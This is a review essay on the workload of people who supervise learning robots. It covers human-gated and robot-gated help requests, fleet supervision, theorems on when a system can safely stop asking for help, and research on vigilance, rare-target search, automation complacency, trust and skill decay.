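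Several other recent methods also adjust what the robot learns from rescued attempts. *ReF-HIL* corrects for up to ten of the robot's actions before each intervention, much as Sirius discards 15. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats an intervention as evidence that the person preferred a different action, and uses it to reassign credit within the attempt.

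RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains large general-purpose robot models on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts. As *TORL-VLA* describes it, the model also receives information about each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the model would typically do in that situation. This lets it learn from a mixture of good and bad behaviour without copying both equally. However, the method depends on accurate estimates of advantage, and methods of this kind have rarely dealt with rescues explicitly.

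A robot that learns the wrong lesson from a rescue will need the same rescue again, so better credit assignment should reduce how often the supervisor repeats a correction. With all of these methods, someone still has to notice that the cup has jammed.

### What people report about their workload

The user study in *Easy-IIL* provides the best recent evidence on how hard this work feels. *Easy-IIL* uses an "assistant expert", a program that can copy a task after a single demonstration. The program finds the object in the camera image, works out how its position differs from the one in the demonstration, and shifts the recorded movements to match.

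The assistant provides the remaining demonstrations while a person watches. In later rounds, control switches at random between the assistant and the policy that is learning. The assistant always has control near the target object, where small errors cause failures. The person steps in only when the task is about to fail.

Ten people aged 20 to 27 tried the system on two simulated tasks, and five of them also used it on two tasks with a real arm. Everyone also used three older methods, including Sirius, in random order. Each method collected 30 recordings per task, ten before the first policy and then five in each of four rounds. Participants rated the whole process on the simplified NASA-TLX, where a lower score means less workload. The table compares Easy-IIL with the older method that had the lowest scores overall:

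| Task | Best older method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball into a hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken into a saucepan, then the lid (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Cup onto a holder (real) | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck into a cooker (real) | 81.7 | 38.3 |

The differences are large and in the same direction on every task. The researchers report them as statistically significant at p < 0.01. With only five participants, their test can't reach that level on a single real-arm task using one pair of scores per person, so the real-arm result probably depends on pooling. But the finished policies performed about as well as those from the older methods, so making the participants' job easier didn't produce a worse robot.

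People performed nine to ten times fewer of the actions, but their workload scores fell by only a little over half. The two figures needn't fall in proportion, because a questionnaire score doesn't measure the quantity of work. Still, one would expect this gap if much of the remaining burden came from watching, which Easy-IIL doesn't try to remove. Settling this would require the six separate ratings rather than their average.

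The study also compares different methods, each rated once at the end. It doesn't compare the first round with the fourth, so it doesn't show whether supervising any of these robots got easier as the robot improved. Some preparation also shifted to a different step, since for every new task a person has to divide the demonstration into stages by hand and mark which parts take place close to an object.

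### Taking people out of data collection

The supervisor would work fewer hours if the robot could practise alone, which has worked for some skills. In their review of self-improving robots, Luo and colleagues (not the HIL-SERL team) describe an early system that learned to grasp from tens of thousands of real attempts, using only the physical outcome as feedback.

But more practice doesn't reliably bring more improvement. The review cites a 2024 study of autonomous data collection by Mirchandani and colleagues for the finding that extra data collected by the robot itself often brings modest gains, which level off and can reverse. One reason is that a robot practising alone may mostly record more of the grasps it already makes well. If it hasn't found the movement that would free a jammed cup, another thousand attempts may not produce it.

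An experiment with Sirius fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues limited the stored data to 500 attempts and compared five rules for discarding the rest. Discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions first worked best. On the nut task, this rule kept about 15% of the data, yet the resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on all of it and needed half as much training to reach 90% success. The opposite rule, discarding the attempts with the most interventions first, did worse.

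Most of the attempts that the operator watched without stepping in added little to what the robot learned, but the operator had to sit through them to find the useful ones. Liu and colleagues still kept some of the robot's unaided attempts because they stabilise training, and earlier studies had found that policies trained without any did worse.

Later systems do better when something other than the learning policy supplies new information. In *Easy-IIL*, the assistant expert succeeded on 91.7% of basketball attempts and 88.9% of chicken attempts. A policy trained on 30 recordings, most of them produced by the assistant, did slightly worse, at 90.0% and 86.1%. With 80 recordings, the policy surpassed the assistant, reaching 97.8% and 94.4%. The gains hadn't levelled off, although there was little room left to improve.

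Liu's system is meant to train robots without a supervisor. Liu looked at when people stepped in during HIL-SERL training, such as when the robot was stuck or about to hit an obstacle, and designed automatic responses to those situations. Lin and colleagues' software instead learns when to step in while the policy is still training.

These results suggest that useful robot data may not require constant human steering, but they are weaker evidence that the robot can practise unattended. Lin and colleagues kept a human override available throughout, and in *Easy-IIL* a person watched both the assistant's demonstrations and the learner's attempts, ready to step in before either failed.

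## Can the system ask for help instead of being watched?

Human-gated systems like Sirius and HIL-SERL need someone watching because only the supervisor decides when to step in. A system-gated robot works alone and calls a person when it needs help. Between calls, the person can do something else or help another robot, so watching time could fall almost to zero.

This works only if the robot asks for help at the right moments. If it asks too often, the person can't get anything else done. If it makes a mistake without asking, the mistake will probably go unnoticed because nobody is watching.

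### How a robot decides to ask

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines two warning signals with a limit on requests for help. In the main test, a simulated robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a cylinder.

One signal is novelty, which the software estimates by training five copies of the policy, each on a different random sample of the same 30 human demonstrations. At every step, each copy proposes a movement, and the software calculates the variance of the proposals. Where the demonstrations covered the situation, the copies have learned similar responses and might propose moving the gripper 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 centimetres to the left, a variance of 0.004. In a situation unlike any demonstration, the training data doesn't determine the response, and the proposals might be 2, −1, 0, 3 and −2 centimetres, a variance of 3.44.

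However, some situations are familiar and still difficult. Every successful demonstration includes the moment when the ring is just above the cylinder, but a small slip there wedges it against the side. The other signal, risk, is meant to cover these cases. A separate network, like the critic in HIL-SERL, estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task if it carries on alone, and the risk is 1 minus this estimate. The network learns from records of people and the robot doing the task, including ten extra attempts that the robot makes alone after every 2,000 steps.

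The software still needs one threshold for novelty and one for risk, above which it requests help. The supervisor chooses a target rate of requests, such as 1% of steps. The software then scores all the situations the robot has been in and sets each threshold so that 1% of the scores lie above it. It recalculates the thresholds after every attempt. Either signal can trigger a request, so the total can exceed the target. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, nearly 2% in all.

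After taking over, the person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the estimated risk is below the median for past situations. This test is stricter than the one for asking for help, so control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

After 10,000 steps of training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 attempts. With HG-DAgger, in which a human decides when to take over, it completed 57. Removing either of ThriftyDAgger's warning signals reduced its successes to 49.

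But limiting requests doesn't limit the work that follows each one. ThriftyDAgger had fewer interventions than HG-DAgger, 84 compared with 124, but they lasted about 49 steps on average instead of 14, so the person steered for 42% of all steps instead of 17%. The policy learned from more than twice as much human steering, which may account for some of its higher score. In a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger used about 47% more human steering than HG-DAgger and did slightly worse, with 52 successes in 100 compared with 56.

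### What interruptions cost

Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people aged 18 to 37 to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the system-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. Robots waited in a queue until the person reached them. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots instead of playing the game. Everyone tried all four methods in random order, for 350 steps each. A session took about ten minutes, or 13 with HG-DAgger because the computer took longer to display three robots.

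| Method | Who decides | Interventions | Time steering | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 533 seconds | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 448 seconds | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 415 seconds | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 365 seconds | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs of cards. Participants steered for about six minutes out of ten and were free for the other four, whereas HG-DAgger required their attention for the whole session.

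SafeDAgger, an older method, interrupted people about every 28 seconds. Participants rated mental demand and frustration, two of the six NASA-TLX scales, from 1 to 5, and gave SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger clearly worse ratings than the other two methods. With SafeDAgger, they often couldn't get far in the card game and felt that the robot kept asking about very similar situations. So frequent requests for help can be about as unpleasant as constant watching.

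The study doesn't show how the workload changes over weeks as a robot improves, because each session was short. The robots could also wait safely for help, which a car in traffic can't always do.

Part of the cost of an interruption is the time it takes to switch tasks. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the supervisor's burden as

burden = L × number of switches + number of human actions

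where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each intervention involves two switches, one into the robot's task and one out of it. Suppose a switch takes as long as five actions. Taking over ten times for two actions each then costs 5 × 20 + 20 = 120 units of time. Taking over twice for ten actions each costs 5 × 4 + 20 = 40, although the person does the same amount of steering.

SafeDAgger hands control to a human supervisor when it predicts that the robot's action will differ a lot from the supervisor's. LazyDAgger does the same but applies a stricter test before the robot takes control back, an idea that ThriftyDAgger later adopted. In three simulated running and walking tasks, LazyDAgger cut switches by an average of 60% compared with SafeDAgger, but its interventions were longer. In two of the tasks, it reduced the supervisor's total burden only if a switch took longer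 than 4.3 actions in one and 7.6 in the other. A trained program acted as the supervisor, so these tests didn't measure how long a person would take to switch.

A person supervised a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. Over ten attempts each, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. LazyDAgger succeeded eight times and SafeDAgger twice. On this task, the reduction in switches made up for the extra actions even if a switch took only a third as long as an action.

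### Do requests fall as the robot improves?

With ThriftyDAgger, how often the robot asks for help is largely a setting. About 1% of past situations score above each threshold, however good the robot has become. Hoque and colleagues suggest that a company could lower the budget after training, or at night when fewer people are available. Halving the budget will roughly halve the number of requests, but it won't reduce the robot's mistakes.

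Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, tried to make a robot's requests for help adapt to its progress. Their method, AIM, trains a network to score the robot's proposed actions. When an expert has taken control, the network learns to score the expert's action −1 and, if the robot's own action differs substantially, to score that action +1. The robot asks for help when its proposed action scores above a threshold. As the policy comes to match the expert, fewer of its actions earn +1, so the scores fall and the robot asks less often. Training also passes scores back to the moments before a disagreement, so that the robot can ask before it makes the mistake.

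In a simple driving simulation with traffic cones and a roadblock, the car's requests for help declined as intended. After 2,000 training steps, it asked only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000, it no longer asked at the roadblock, and by 4,000 it had stopped asking altogether. With ThriftyDAgger, the car was still asking at both places after 4,000 steps.

In a harder driving test, AIM asked for about as much expert help as ThriftyDAgger but learned much more from it. After about 2,000 steps of expert help, the AIM policy succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. The expert had been in control for 24% of AIM's training steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's. In a game where an agent has to find its way through several rooms, AIM needed less help and succeeded more often. The expert controlled 9% of steps instead of 27%, and the final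 success rate was 63% instead of 42%.

AIM also sets its threshold so that 5% of past scores are above it, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that requests will fall. The experts were trained programs that answered immediately. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert behaves correctly, and they ran no study with people. Their results show that a robot's requests can follow its progress, but not how much work this saves a person.

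### One person and many robots

If robots call when they need help, a few people can look after a large fleet, but software has to decide which robots get help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives every robot a priority score at each step. In the version that worked best, the highest priority goes to robots that can't continue without a reset, such as one that has fallen over, followed by robots in unfamiliar situations and then those at risk of needing a reset.

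When a person becomes free, they go to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. Someone resetting a robot finishes the reset, and someone steering one stays for a minimum time, so the software doesn't keep moving people around. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if somebody is free. All the robots share one policy, so correcting one can improve the whole fleet.

At first, the software leaves stuck robots where they are and has people steer the others. A robot with a poor policy would soon get stuck again after a reset, whereas steering produces training data. The fleet gets less done during this period so that people can spend more time teaching it.

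To compare ways of allocating people, Hoque and colleagues introduced a measure called return on human effort:

return = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + time people spend helping)

Suppose two people look after 20 robots. The robots complete 600 tasks, each worth a reward of 1, and people spend 29 units of time helping. The return is (2 ÷ 20) × 600 ÷ (1 + 29) = 2. If the robots later complete the same 600 tasks with 14 units of help, the return doubles to 4. It also doubles if they complete 1,200 tasks with the original 29 units of help. The measure is useful for judging how productive human help is, but a higher return doesn't mean that anyone has less to do. It also counts only the time people spend assigned to a robot, which leaves out time spent waiting for a call.

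In simulations with 100 robots and ten programs standing in for people, the best version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other methods. The gain was small with four real arms pushing blocks and two people helping over the internet. Hoque and colleagues think this is partly because people are less consistent than programs. If two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, so the policy becomes uncertain between them and the robot may ask for help it doesn't need. The model also assumes that people understand each robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly.

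Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle fan-out, a term that Hoque and colleagues trace to a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood. A simple formula gives the upper limit:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone + time per intervention) ÷ time per intervention

Plus One Robotics makes vision systems for parcel-picking arms. When a robot's confidence in a pick is too low, a remote supervisor looks at the camera image and shows the robot which parcel to take. Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that this usually takes about six seconds, which is a realistic figure for the time per intervention. If each robot can work alone for 300 seconds between requests, or about 125 picks at 25 a minute, the fan-out is (300 + 6) ÷ 6 = 51 robots.

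Fifty-one robots is a maximum, because the person would be helping every second of the shift and the requests would have to arrive exactly six seconds apart. In practice, some requests would arrive together and robots would have to wait. If the person also needs four seconds to understand each new scene, each intervention takes ten seconds and the limit drops to 31.

A company might therefore start with 25 robots per person. Suppose the robots then improve and can work alone for ten times as long:

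| Time alone between requests | Robots per person | Requests per hour | Time spent helping per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 25 | 294 | 29 minutes |
| 3,000 seconds | 25 | 30 | 3 minutes |
| 3,000 seconds | 250 | 299 | 30 minutes |

If each robot asks for help only a tenth as often, a person who still supervises 25 robots has about 90% less work. If the company instead gives each person 250 robots, the workload doesn't fall at all. The company has a strong incentive to do this because it gets ten times as many working robots with the same staff. Robotics 24/7 reports that at Plus One, requests have been falling while the number of robots per supervisor has been rising, but it gives no figures that would show whether supervisors are now busier.

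Their work might also get harder. If retraining removes the easy, repetitive requests, a larger share of the rest will involve something strange. Nieves doesn't expect these to run out, because warehouses keep receiving new packages and old products in new wrapping. He thinks a fully autonomous warehouse that had learned every product in the building would work "for about two days".

Fan-out also doesn't measure the effort that goes into learning. Plus One selects and labels the interventions it uses for training, and deliberately leaves some out. If a box bursts, for instance, the robot could learn to put each loose item on the conveyor, but the sorting machines further along can handle only whole parcels.

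### What the theorems guarantee

A few mistakes are tolerable for robots in a warehouse, but in other settings a single mistake could be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that a system in such a setting can't in general gradually stop asking for help, except under certain conditions.

In their model, a system faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through the whole series. The system's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus its own. If the mentor would have a 99% chance and the system a 90% chance, the regret is 0.09. Ideally, both the regret and the share of situations in which the system asks for help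 would approach zero as the series gets longer.

According to the negative result, if the share of requests approaches zero, the regret can approach 1 in the worst case, meaning the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. An example based on the proof shows how small risks add up to this. Suppose a system faces a million situations of 10,000 kinds, all equally common. It has two possible actions, and knowing which is right for one kind of situation doesn't help it choose for the others.

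If the system asks 1,000 questions, it learns the right action for at most 1,000 kinds of situation. It has to guess in the other 9,000 kinds, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 situations. Even if each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the system has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one. The mentor is certain to avoid one because it always knows the right action.

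The positive result applies when the mentor's behaviour is learnable. Roughly, this means the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough for a learner to find a good match from examples. The system keeps a list of candidate rules. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor what to do and gives less weight to the rules that got the answer wrong. The rest of the time, it picks a rule, favouring those with more weight, and takes the proposed action if the mentor has ever done so in a similar situation, or asks the mentor if not.

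The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits how much harm each mistake can do. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking then both approach zero.

In that model, the system only has to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that also have a job to do and whose actions can have permanent effects. Suppose a system faces two unmarked doors, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can't find out which is which by trial and error without risking low rewards forever, but it can ask a mentor who knows. Under similar conditions, the system's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking.

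The conditions are demanding, especially for the mentor. The mentor must follow a fixed rule, giving the same answer to the same question on the first day and after a million uneventful steps, and must answer before the system acts. The mentor must also never get tired or distracted, as real supervisors may when calls are rare. The theorems compare the system with the mentor, so the mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but a system with a careless mentor may turn out just as careless.

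The system must also be able to rely on experience from similar situations, so an action that was safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 millimetre spot on an X-ray probably carries a similar risk of cancer to a 3.1 millimetre spot. The system must measure this similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they describe building one as a major open problem.

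Even when all the conditions hold, the guaranteed fall in requests can be extremely slow. In the 2025 result, the limit on the request rate shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many steps with one measurement, and about four million times as many with ten. A real system might do much better, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting it with a set of examples would help a lot.

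The total number of requests can also keep growing while the rate falls. If a system runs 16 times as long and asks half as often, the mentor answers eight times as many questions.

### Mistakes the robot doesn't ask about

All these methods have trouble when a robot is confidently wrong. Five copies of a policy trained on the same demonstrations can all propose the same bad movement, and their agreement then looks like competence. The network that estimates risk can also underestimate it.

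In the fabric-folding experiment, LazyDAgger failed in two of its ten attempts, both times because the robot didn't ask for help even though its action was far from what the person would have done. The same problem caused three of SafeDAgger's eight failures. LazyDAgger made the person's work easier by switching control less often, but this didn't address these errors, because both methods use the same test to decide when to ask.

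Cai and colleagues give an example from simulated driving. When a car ahead suddenly turned right, the expert judged that it had to intervene, but the copies of the policy didn't disagree enough to trigger a request for help. On a later curve they did, and the method requested help that the car didn't need. AIM is designed to follow the expert's judgement more closely, but its score is also a learned estimate and can be wrong.

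ThriftyDAgger did better when people were available to help the trained robot. It completed the ring task in all 20 attempts, while LazyDAgger completed it in 11 of 20. It also succeeded in all 15 attempts at threading a cable around pegs with a real surgical robot. This is encouraging, but 20 successes in 20 attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

Confident mistakes also make the number of requests a poor measure of safety. Suppose the warehouse arm would make ten mistakes a day without help, and it asks for help before nine of them, so it makes only one. After retraining, it would make six without help but asks before only three. Requests before a mistake have fallen by two-thirds and the supervisor has less to do, but the arm now makes three mistakes a day instead of one. In a human-gated system, the supervisor would at least have had a chance to see them.

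One remedy is to check some of the robot's work at random, however confident it is. The systems in both sets of theorems do this when they ask random questions in familiar situations. But it takes many checks to find rare mistakes. If the arm makes 1,000 picks a day, including one unreported mistake, and someone checks ten of them at random each day, they will find a mistake about once every 100 days.

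Another remedy is to check the result with separate equipment. Plus One uses a second camera to check each parcel after the arm puts it down. The camera can detect that the arm picked up two parcels at once, even if the robot's confidence in the pick was high. In a version for the delivery company DHL, the conveyor then runs backwards and drops the parcels into a reject bin, where an employee sorts them out. This works well for two parcels stuck together, because the mistake is easy to see and undo. The camera could also detect a smashed bottle, but not in time to prevent the damage.

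## Do people watch less well as mistakes become rare?

When a robot makes a mistake without asking for help, a person who is watching may still catch it. Experiments mostly support the common-sense worry that people catch a smaller share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. But if the robot makes far fewer mistakes, the total number that people miss can still fall.

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants where a control system runs the process while an operator watches, ready to take over. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, which tested how well people look out for occasional signals, she argued that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The warehouse arm takes five and a half hours to make 1,000 picks,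 and at an error rate of 0.1%, it makes only one mistake in that time.

Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this kind of watching. But then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working properly, and she thought operators would check it poorly if it had worked acceptably for a long time. A traditional way to hold their attention was to make them keep a log, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

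She also saw that checking a system gets harder as the system improves. Engineers install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If the computer considers more information than a person can, and faster, the person can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A supervisor who sees the retrained arm use an unfamiliar grip may not know whether it's about to drop the bottle or has found a better way to hold it.

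### Steady automation and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch the failures of an automatic monitor. Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while the monitor looked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed.

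The routine's reliability stayed the same for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first evidence that complacency affects how well people perform.

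The steady routines included both good and poor ones, so this comparison is about constancy. It doesn't show that people watch less well simply because a system makes fewer mistakes. It may still apply to the warehouse arm, which improves with each monthly release but behaves much the same between releases.

The result also depended on how much else people had to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, so they probably missed them when they had other tasks because they were busy with the steering and the fuel. This fits the Sirius result, where an operator watched one robot and every supervised attempt succeeded. However, the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so they don't test Bainbridge's claim about longer watches.

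An employer probably won't have a supervisor just watch a robot that rarely fails, and may add a second robot or some packing. The supervisor would then move from the condition in which people only had to watch, and did well, to the one in which they did badly.

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. This bias leads people to overlook problems that a decision aid fails to flag, or to follow the aid's advice when it's wrong.

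### Looking for something rare

Researchers have studied rarity more directly in visual search experiments. People look at one image after another and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Researchers can change how often a target appears while keeping the images otherwise similar.

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across many tasks, making targets rarer has raised the share missed from 10% to 30–40% or more.

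Professionals are susceptible too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not be the only cause. Drivers are also more likely to miss a road hazard when hazards become rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, whereas the signals in vigilance experiments come and go. Radiologists still have trouble spotting cancers when they are rare, and there are only three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America. Watching a robot arm live is more like a vigilance experiment, because the gripper may slip while the supervisor is looking elsewhere. Reviewing recordings, which is more like reading mammograms,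 removes that risk, but the search experiments suggest that reviewers would still miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare.

The experiments also cover only part of the range that matters for a learning system. Caruso and colleagues count anything from 1% to 30% as low prevalence and compare it with about 50%. By that standard, the arm's 10% error rate on its first day is already low. The research gives good reason to expect a higher miss rate at 1% than at 50%, but much less information about how the miss rate changes between 1% and 0.1%.

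### Wandering minds, thresholds and good sense

One explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a letter T among Ls on their own computers. Each person completed 1,420 searches, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. The analysis covered 60 people.

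People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and those searching for rare targets missed a larger share of them. To the researchers' surprise, mind wandering accounted for most of this low-prevalence effect in most of their analyses. The evidence is limited because people reported their own mind wandering and the researchers didn't control it. In the rare-target group, each person saw only 142 targets and was asked about mind wandering in roughly 36 of those searches.

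If this explanation is right, the fault may lie more with the job than with the person. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective supervisors need power over the system, knowledge of the situation, good intentions and control over their own actions. Their example is someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't keep their mind from drifting. Such a person may fail to act in time even with a working stop button and the intention to use it.

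The more established explanation is that people become more reluctant to report a target, such as a bad pick. Suppose the supervisor gives each pick a rough mental score for how suspicious it looks, and steps in when the score passes a threshold. Signal detection theory calls this threshold the *criterion*, and calls how well the scores separate bad picks from good ones *sensitivity*. When targets are rare, people raise the threshold, so they miss more targets but give fewer false alarms. They may also stop searching sooner. A meta-analysis by Horowitz, which Caruso and colleagues build on, found that the threshold changed but sensitivity did not.

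This seems to depend largely on feedback. In an experiment by Song and Wolfe on spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Lyu and colleagues found the same when novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells. People who keep hearing that they were right to report nothing probably stop expecting to find anything.

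Without feedback, the threshold can even move the other way. When Levari and colleagues made one category of image rarer and gave no feedback, people began to include borderline cases in it. A supervisor who rarely sees a dropped bottle might start stopping the arm for clumsy picks that they used to let pass. In search tasks, though, withholding feedback has usually removed the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

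These two explanations may apply in different conditions. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, so that people wouldn't connect their mistakes with their wandering thoughts. The threshold usually moves least without feedback, so mind wandering may explain more of their result. The supervisor of the warehouse arm usually sees at once that a pick has gone well, so both a shifting threshold and mind wandering could be problems there.

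There is also a case for saying that people who check less are often being sensible. Suppose that good picks have suspicion scores averaging 0 and bad picks have scores averaging 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Missing a bad pick costs as much as ten needless stops. The threshold that minimises the total cost then depends on how often the arm fails:

| Error rate | Best threshold | Mistakes caught | Needless stops per 1,000 picks |
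|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 85% | 154 |
| 1% | 2.15 | 44% | 16 |

This imaginary supervisor never gets tired or bored, but the share of mistakes they catch still falls by almost half. If they kept the old threshold, they would catch about four more of the ten remaining mistakes but also make more than 150 extra needless stops. Catching four mistakes is worth only about 40 needless stops.

The same reasoning applies to watching time. Spending five and a half hours watching to catch one botched pick isn't worth the wages if the result is a dented box, but it may well be if the mistake could injure someone. Complacency means checking less than the remaining errors warrant, so a falling catch rate alone doesn't show it. We also need to know how much harm a missed mistake does and what else the person could have done with the time.

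However, a supervisor can't make this trade-off well without knowing the true error rate, and their main evidence for it is the mistakes they notice. If the arm makes ten mistakes and they notice five, the error rate looks half as high as it is. They may then reasonably check less and notice even fewer. Missed mistakes can also harm someone other than the supervisor. A supervisor whose boss complains about every needless stop but never hears about broken bottles has good reason to set a high threshold for stopping the arm, even if customers would prefer a lower one.

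### Trust in a system that improves

A supervisor who has seen a robot arm drop bottles for weeks might also distrust it long after it has stopped dropping them. That would cause the opposite problem, needless checking and takeovers.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, followed up an experiment with a computerised adviser whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% over 300 trials. Trust declined in both groups, although the researchers had expected it to follow reliability. Trust did rise in a second version where the adviser started at 70% reliability, which suggests that it is hard to build trust after a very poor start.

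In the follow-up, people saw an image made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and judged which colour was more common. They then saw the adviser's answer and could change their own. The adviser's reliability changed by ten percentage points after every 50 trials. Every ten trials, people rated their trust in the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysis covered 80 people, 40 in each group.

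This time, reported trust didn't change noticeably in either group. But when the adviser disagreed with them, people with the improving adviser became somewhat more likely to switch to its answer, and people with the deteriorating one became less likely to. Neither trend was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the groups was. So reported trust may be a poor guide to how much people rely on a system.

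Nobody in that experiment learned whether their answers were right, which may be why trust didn't follow reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a similar experiment in which 80 people were given the correct answer after every trial, and trust still didn't follow reliability. People whose adviser was always right at first trusted it more throughout, even though it ended up no better than chance. People whose adviser started out no better than chance never came to trust it more, although it was always right by the end.

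People's final answers became more accurate as the adviser improved and less accurate as it got worse. Holland and Neyedli interpret this as a sign of complacency, because people kept relying on the adviser. But someone who follows an adviser equally often throughout will do better when its advice is better, so researchers have to measure checking directly to see whether people do less of it.

If first impressions last this long at work, it matters when a company introduces supervisors to a learning system. People who start in the bad first week may keep intervening needlessly, while those who join after several updates may trust the system too much if it later gets worse. But an online task with coloured squares is weak evidence for this, because it takes one sitting and wrong answers harm nobody.

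None of these experiments on monitoring, visual search or trust used a system that learned from the people supervising it. Researchers set the adviser's reliability in advance, so it improved on schedule whatever people did. A supervisor whose correction fixes the slipping bottle might pay closer attention afterwards, or might decide that the arm no longer needs watching. In the recent robot experiments, such as *Q-OIL* and the work of Ai and colleagues, the policies did learn. But the researchers mainly reported when and how often people took over and how well the robots then did, which reveals little about the mistakes people missed.

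### Losing the ability to take over

Noticing a mistake is useful only if the supervisor can act on it. In the warehouse example, cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% reduces the supervisor's steering practice from 100 minutes a day to one.

Bainbridge argued that skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how strongly to act and when. An experienced operator needs few actions to bring a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. A once-skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. After taking over, they may be unable to tell whether the process is faulty or they misjudged their last action. Because people usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than normal.

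Knowledge fades as well. Bainbridge compared it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. She suspected that the automated plants of her day worked partly because their operators had once run the process by hand. Later generations of operators wouldn't have that experience.

A person who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but a supervisor who has to save a falling bottle has only a second or two.

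Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, but she didn't measure skill loss. The studies she cites for the difference in control compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They don't follow the same people before and after automation, so they can't show how fast skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

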